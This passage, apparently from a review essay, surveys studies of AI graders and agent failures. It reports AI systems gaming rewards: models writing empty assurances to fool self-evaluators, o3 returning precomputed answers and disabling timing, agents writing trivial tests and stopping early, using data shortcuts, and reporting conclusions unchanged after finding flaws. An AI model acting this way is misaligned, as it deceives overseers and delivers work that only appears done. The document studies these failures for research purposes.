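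Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report a more favourable result for model judges in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, for instance by writing the expected test answers into the program or editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and adding tests that the agents had not seen improved detection only slightly.

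Park and Choi argue that these findings fit together, and they are partly right. A model judge can catch a program that contains a list of test answers because the cheating is visible in the code, but it can't tell from a web page how many people will sign up. Advani's judges, however, did little better than guessing even though they could read the agents' actions and the task specification. A stronger or better-trained judge might therefore help with customer-service tasks, but it still couldn't know a signup count it hadn't been given. The essay experiment shows that a judge can also have all the evidence and still go wrong because it shares the author's history.

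A developer who wants to use a model judge should check that the judge can see the evidence, then measure whether it uses that evidence. Both steps require cases where the developer already knows the right verdict.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

In these studies, the judge's mistakes affected one piece of work at a time. But if its verdicts become the reward in training, the agent can learn to produce whatever the judge gets wrong. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used an evaluator's verdicts as the reward to train a small language model on school mathematics. After each solution, they prompted the evaluator with "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". In the main experiment the evaluator was the model itself, so it changed during training.

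At first, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to above 90, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. But after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as calling its answer "the only logical conclusion", and to repeat the answer many times.

Adding evaluators did not prevent the collapse. A panel of four models gave a smoother reward, but the trained model found phrases that most of them accepted. The reward models in earlier experiments had similarly shared blind spots.

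What did help was a small number of correct answers. When the evaluator saw the true answer for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 percent it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it punishes a confident "no" severely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bluff convinces the evaluator with a probability of 99 percent when it does not know the answer and 0.01 percent when it does, while an honest solution always gets 95 percent. Without any known answers, the bluff earns ln 0.99 = −0.01 and the honest solution earns ln 0.95 = −0.05, so bluffing pays. If the evaluator knows 1 percent of the answers, the bluff earns

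0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.0001 = −0.10

on average, and honesty pays. If the reward were the plain probability, the bluff would still win, by 0.98 to 0.95.

The anchor here is an answer key, which the model cannot influence. The result is encouraging because a developer may be able to afford a key for 1 percent of the problems even when a full key would be too expensive. But it comes from school mathematics, where each answer is a single number. It is less clear what would count as a known answer for an essay or a business plan.

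Even correct answers specify only part of what a developer wants. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed models the true answer to each problem during training and a random one during testing. Models trained on the correct answers, or on whether the answer was correct, learned to justify whatever number they saw. A model trained on whether its solution followed logically from the problem mostly avoided this and scored over 80 percent despite the misleading numbers.

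### Changing the grader during training

If an agent learns to exploit a grader, another option is to repair the grader during training. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write essays, with a larger model grading them against a rubric. At regular intervals, another large model read a sample of the essays, their scores and the current rubric. It looked for loopholes and inaccurate scores, then rewrote the rubric. It did this 40 times in one training run.

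When the experiment used a fixed rubric written by experts and the larger of two graders, the trained model often submitted only a title, and the grader still often gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. Runs with a changing rubric also produced title-only essays, very short answers and answers in Chinese, but rewriting the rubric dealt with them.

Essays from these runs also won more comparisons than essays from training with a rubric that people had refined over more than 60 training runs. With the larger grader, the ratings were 1064 and 1003, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of direct comparisons under the usual formula. But this result depends on another model judge, GPT-4o, which may be biased. On a summarisation task, Kim and colleagues' method produced summaries closer to human-written ones, but GPT-4o preferred the output of a model trained with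 a rubric that GPT-4o had helped to write. They suspect favouritism but have not tested for it.

The more convincing evidence comes from tasks whose answers did not depend on GPT-4o. On moral dilemmas, the changing rubric raised agreement with human verdicts from 64 to 69 percent, even though training had not used those verdicts. On mathematics problems, it beat the best fixed rubric by only about 1 percentage point.

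The model that rewrites the rubric is guided by general instructions that people wrote and, for some tasks, by reference solutions, but nothing checks its rewrites during training. It should be able to notice a title without an essay, which looks wrong to almost any reader. It would probably miss an invented source that both it and the grader found convincing, and its next rubric might even reward such sources.

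Other methods also add a level above the grader, and they differ mainly in what keeps that level accurate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to judge written critiques, and keeps updating it on one dataset as the critiques change, before using it on the rest of the data. The method therefore depends on how well that dataset covers the new critiques. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes penalties for them. The language model can correct the reward model only where it is better at judging which habits are bad.

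Some methods use no outside information during training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model judges its own judgments and learns from the results. Its judgments came to agree better with human ones, but the researchers had to add a separate control to stop its answers from getting longer. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* has several copies of a model criticise one another's solutions, and rewards a critique when it leads to a better solution. With no external judge, the same model has to decide which solutions are better. Both papers report improvements, which is plausible if the model starts with fairly good judgment. Neither method has a way to correct an error that all copies of the model share.

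A designer can also choose the wrong measure of a grader's quality. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repeatedly revises the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics, and tests the rubrics against an adversary that tries to exploit them. The paper warns that choosing the instructions that leave the largest gap between the scores of honest answers and exploits can favour easier rubrics. The exploits already scored near the maximum, so an easier rubric simply raises the scores of honest answers. The paper therefore uses a different measure, and leaves the final decision to fixed rules and to code that controls the number of criteria and their points.

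## What working agents do when they are stuck or wrong

Even with a correct failure signal, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, and change what it does. A coding agent whose program fails a test might overlook the failure in a long log, see it and blame the test, or know that the program is wrong and submit it anyway. The second-order specification problem mainly affects noticing, because a detector with the wrong standard misses the failure. But agents often notice a failure and then misdiagnose it or respond to it badly.

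### Blaming the click

*LONGPUZZLEBENCH* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games. The agents saw screenshots and played with clicks, drags and key presses. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and the level is lost when no holes are left. The game does not announce the loss, but further moves stop working.

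The researchers restored 24 lost boards and let GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, continue from each. It recovered in 8 of 24 runs. In two thirds of the runs, it blamed the rejected moves on its own clicking errors and tried other targets. When the researchers truthfully told it that the board required recovery, it recovered in 23 runs and blamed its clicking in 3. Across three models, this statement raised the number of recoveries from 7 to 16 out of 18 runs. No model restarted a board that it could still have solved.

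The model had noticed that its moves were failing, and it could restart the level, since naming the restart button brought no further improvement. But it usually misexplained the failures by blaming the click. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a reasonable default, because in most software a rejected action often means a missed click. The experiment did not examine whether the model learned this default from ordinary software. If it did, its training gave it a wrong explanation of failure, but not a wrong standard for what counts as failure.

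The hint may have done more than correct the explanation, because telling a model that a board requires recovery is close to telling it what to do. A plainer hint, such as "there are no free holes", might have worked less well. In a second game, Nut and Bolt, no model recovered with or without a hint.

Recovering did not lead to success either. None of the 153 runs that continued from a lost board completed the level. Of the 45 runs that recovered after a hint, 34 reached another dead end, typically about two minutes later. The researchers also let the model retry with its full previous attempt in memory, with its own summary of that attempt, or with no memory of it. No retry completed the level, and 79 percent ended in exactly the same dead end as before.

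The summaries suggest why memory did not help. All 24 attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered. None mentioned that the free holes had run out, and 15 recommended that the next attempt resume the failed one. A card explaining the rules raised the share of rules the model could state correctly from 43 to 88 percent, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 percent.

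The study's one human player also hit these dead ends, losing 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels this way, but eventually completed every level. On one hard level, both the human and GPT-6-Astra, the strongest agent, began by filling all four free holes. The human then changed the opening and finished on the third attempt. Astra, which could also write and run code in this test, hit the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth.

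A designer can also have a separate model diagnose the problem. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for competition mathematics. One model proposes each step of a solution and another checks it. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, or a computation runs out of time, an ordinary program calls a supervising model that has a record of all earlier attempts. The supervisor can order a return to an earlier step or a new plan that avoids approaches that have already failed. It can also forbid further use of code.

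The system scored 93.75 percent on one difficult set of problems, compared with 80.21 percent for the best alternative, and Wu and colleagues report that it performed worse when they removed key components. The supervisor is still a language model and could also settle on a wrong explanation, so remembering every attempt is useful only if it draws the right lesson from them.

### Finding a flaw and submitting anyway

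Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in which agents attempted scientific research. They turned published papers into 100 tasks, each describing the state of a field and an unresolved problem but withholding the paper's findings. Eight agents attempted every task, which required them to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. An AI judge read the complete record of each run, including code and data files, and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

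In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and reported its conclusion unchanged. This was the most common failure. In one run, an agent forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems noted that its comparison baseline was broken. It could have fixed the baseline with one line of code, but it left the baseline as it was and opened its abstract with the faulty comparison.

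The agents also overlooked many flaws. In 72 percent of runs, the report described a method that differed from what the code did, and in 77.5 percent it contained a conclusion that the method did not support. The evidence was usually in files the agent had created, but the agent never compared them with the report.

An agent can respond badly even when its score shows where the problem is. One task scored an agent by its average improvement over a reference solution across six subproblems. By the fourth attempt, the average was −2.03, mostly because of one subproblem at −12.1. The agent recognized that this subproblem dominated the average and tried it once more, then moved to one where it was already ahead. It raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by only 0.07. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort. But the agent had concluded that the data limited what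 it could achieve on the hard subproblem, and moving on made sense if that was true.

The figure of 660 runs is uncertain because it comes from the AI judge. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts had found about 85 percent of the failures the judge reported, and the judge caught about 81 percent of the failures the experts found. These percentages cover all 45 kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the results for the group that includes uncorrected flaws, because identifying them takes more judgment. The judge also found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, so its standard may have been demanding. Even so, this failure would be rare only if the true rate were far lower than the judge's figure.

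Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a loop of checking their work, revising it and questioning their approach. They attribute the failures to the models because the same ones appeared in all eight agents. Their comparison doesn't support that inference, because each model ran in only one software environment, six of the eight shared the same one, and all followed the same six-stage procedure. The procedure may explain much of the result because, as the researchers note, nothing in the system required the review to change the report.

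To help settle this, they suggest refusing a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, but they have not tested the idea. It might work well for agents that already write down their flaws, but agents trained under this rule could learn to leave the flaws out.

Asking agents to reflect more may not stop them from exploiting shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* includes tasks in which the training data contain near-copies of the test examples, so an agent can look up answers instead of predicting them. This raises the visible score but does not help on hidden data. Agents exploited a shortcut in 40 of 71 runs when they had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and in 35 of 63 runs when they did not, or about 56 percent in both cases. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

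A written rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate from 60 to 54 percent. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62 to 38 percent. Four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

Many of the agents recognised the shortcut they were using, but they usually presented it as a successful strategy. This was a defensible reading of the task when the instructions asked only for the highest visible score, but much less so when the instructions included the rule.

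### Models that know they are cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives clearer evidence that a model can recognise its own reward hacking as wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

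METR contrasts this with CoastRunners, whose agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. The circularity argument fits that agent well, because nearly everything it had learned about success came from the score. A language model, by contrast, reads a large amount of text before its reward training, including people's explanations of what speed tests are for and what counts as cheating on them. Such text would differ between the two worlds with identical rewards, so the model can use it to work out which world it is in. The answers from o3 show that a model can retain this knowledge through later training that also teaches it to exploit graders.

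For familiar tasks, this weakens the argument considerably, since the model's idea of failure does not have to come from its reward. But o3 did not apply this knowledge before it acted. On a different task, METR tried four additional instructions, with 20 runs each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack the reward in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack the reward in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that a model might treat such tasks as games where unconventional solutions are welcome.

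On some tasks, o3 consistently judged that its hacks matched what users wanted. These tasks may have been ambiguous, or reward training may have changed the model's standard. Researchers could investigate by asking a version of the model from before reward training the same questions, though that version might be worse at answering questions in general.

o3 gave its verdict only when somebody asked whether it had followed the user's intention, which is the right standard. An agent that asks itself whether its work will pass may reach a different answer. So reward training can still determine which standard the agent uses while it works, even if it knows a better one.

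How often this matters depends on the task. An earlier version of o3 hacked the reward in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where it could see the whole scoring function. That model is more than a year old, but the newer agents in *BAITBENCH* still often use a shortcut even when they recognise it as one.

### Stopping at an easy check

An agent can also set its own standard too low. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a pattern observed while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests its grader will probably run, writes a few easy ones, and declares the task finished when they pass. It doesn't test unusual inputs, and the program does not meet the real requirement.

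Fu takes an example from work at DeepMind. An agent writes a test that gives a program an empty list and expects an empty list back. It then writes a program that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the program passes it, but is useless.

The agent in this example has written its own failure detector and chosen a test that its program will pass, so the test is not an outside check. A monitor for cheating might still find nothing wrong, because the agent has not edited the grader's tests or looked up hidden answers. If the grader is as lenient as the agent expects, the agent also gets the full reward.

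This is Fu's own analysis, and it gives no figures for how often the agents did this. Fu supports it with statements from AI companies. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, use "reward seeking" to mean a model's tendency to adapt to what it believes its grader rewards. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, as Fu quotes it, uses "agentic laziness" to mean stopping too early, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. These statements separately support the claims that models adapt to their graders and that they stop early. Fu mainly infers that agents stop early because they expect a shallow check, though the inference is plausible.

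Fu also says that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Results from the puzzle games suggest otherwise. When limited to clicks and key presses, the three weakest of six OpenAI models abandoned between 56 and 69 percent of their episodes, while the two strongest, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol, abandoned none. This doesn't refute the claim, because giving up on an unsolved puzzle differs from declaring success after an easy test, which would have to be measured separately.

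According to Fu, forcing the agent to keep working longer or training it on better examples can help a lot. More time probably helps a careless agent, but it may do little for one that still expects a shallow check, because that agent can use the time to write more easy tests.

### Fixed rules for detecting loops

Developers can also detect some failures with fixed rules that do not use the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit on the number of steps, such as 50, and alarms for repeated tool calls and for a state that has stopped changing. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) also lists timeouts, retry limits and spending budgets, and notes that common software for building agents already provides such limits. These limits work only if they cover the whole loop. For example, limiting retries of one tool will not stop two agents that keep passing a task back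 and forth.

An agent can repeat itself while making progress. For example, a coding agent may run the same test command after every edit as it improves a program. A rule that flags repeated commands can avoid this false alarm by also checking whether the files have changed.

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe a rule of this kind for an agent that operates Android phones. The agent comes from Minitap, the company where several of the researchers work. The rule identifies each screen by its app and the contents of its elements, ignoring the clock so that a change of time does not count as a new screen. It triggers in any of these cases:

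- The agent has taken the same action on the same screen at least three times in the last 12 steps.
- Three actions in a row have left the screen unchanged.
- The last eight steps have shown no more than two different screens.

The first time the rule triggers, the system sends a warning, with the evidence, to the model that chooses the agent's actions. If the rule triggers again before the agent reaches a new screen, the system marks the current part of the task as failed and makes a new plan.

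The researchers tested the rule on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone apps, with two runs per task. The agent succeeded in 79.4 percent of runs with the rule and 80.0 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of removing the rule ran from −5.0 to +6.1 percentage points, so the researchers found no benefit but could have missed a small one. One reason may be that the rule triggered in only 22 of the 232 runs on the full set of 116 tasks. The agent also had instructions to review its past failures and change strategy, which may have ended many loops before the rule could.

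Loops were also a minority of the failures. Favreau and colleagues classified 105 failed runs of a simpler, single-model agent without these safeguards. Twenty were repetitive loops, 31 were errors in reading the screen or locating things on it, seven were misunderstandings of the task, and five were cases of stopping too early. A perfect loop detector would have caught about a fifth of the failures, and the agent would still have needed a better strategy after each warning.

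Repetition can still be a useful sign of being stuck. In Maze Paint, another of the puzzle games, the player slides around a board to paint every cell. When at least four fifths of the board was painted, 30 percent of valid moves in failed attempts returned the game to an exact earlier state, compared with 6 percent in successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution that the failed attempts may have involved harder levels.

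A fixed rule can even catch a specification failure. In the gridworld version of CoastRunners, the agent earns its reward by stepping on and off the same tile. The Android rule would trigger by the fifth move, because by then the agent would have taken the same action from the same cell three times. It would not flag an agent that circled the track in laps of at least six moves. The rule works here only because its designer decided that very short cycles are a bad sign.

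The same rule would probably fail to detect the boat in the original game, where moving boats and a rising score keep changing the screen. It would have a similar problem with the agent in *Pokémon Red* that stayed to watch the water and flowers. A designer could make the rule ignore these changes, as Minitap did with the clock, but would first have to know which changes were irrelevant. Training an agent to avoid the alarm would also be risky, because an agent that alternated between two screens could learn to visit a third now and then just to keep the alarm from going off.

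Fixed rules are least useful when an agent does varied, well-rewarded work on the wrong thing. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to learn from data how to solve a class of equations. It learned from the task's documentation that one equation had an exact solution, submitted that formula without reading the training data, and got an error close to zero. A loop detector would not have flagged this agent, or the web agent that passed 57 cycles by writing a new analysis each time. A step budget would eventually have stopped the web agent, but it would not have shown that the analyses were useless.

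### Whether better self-monitoring would help alignment

People working on a hard problem often stop to ask whether their approach is working, how much care a decision deserves, and whether they believe a conclusion only because it suits them. Language models seem to do this less reliably. If they monitored their own thinking better, they would make fewer mistakes, and this could help with alignment.

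Developers plan to use models to help with alignment research, where a convincing but mistaken argument can be hard to detect. A model that caught its own mistakes, and its tendency to agree with the user, would be a more reliable assistant. It would also behave more consistently. For example, if its training mostly favoured honest work, it might detect that editing a test conflicts with that training, and stop before doing it.

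One objection to improving self-monitoring is that it would also make models more capable in general, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Supporters can reply that developers will pursue it anyway because reliable products are valuable. They can also argue that the gain in safety may outweigh the gain in capability, though nobody has shown that it would.

A more serious objection is that self-monitoring serves whatever aims a model already has. If those aims are bad, the model will pursue them more consistently, and it may also make fewer of the visible mistakes that would have alerted its developers. For example, better self-monitoring would help the boat in CoastRunners notice sooner that it had drifted out of the lagoon, and steer back in to collect more points instead of finishing the race. The case for self-monitoring therefore depends on the model's values already being good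 enough, and it's unclear how good they need to be.

The case for improving error detection is stronger for models that already have the right standard, as o3 did when it condemned its own plan. But better detection might have changed little, because o3 could judge the plan correctly when asked and the research agents had already written down their flaws. These agents needed a reason to act on what they knew, and training on a flawed reward discourages them from doing so.

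Developers could instead reward agents for acting on their doubts, as Sin and colleagues did using a simulator. For most research and programming, developers would need another way to tell justified doubts from unjustified ones.
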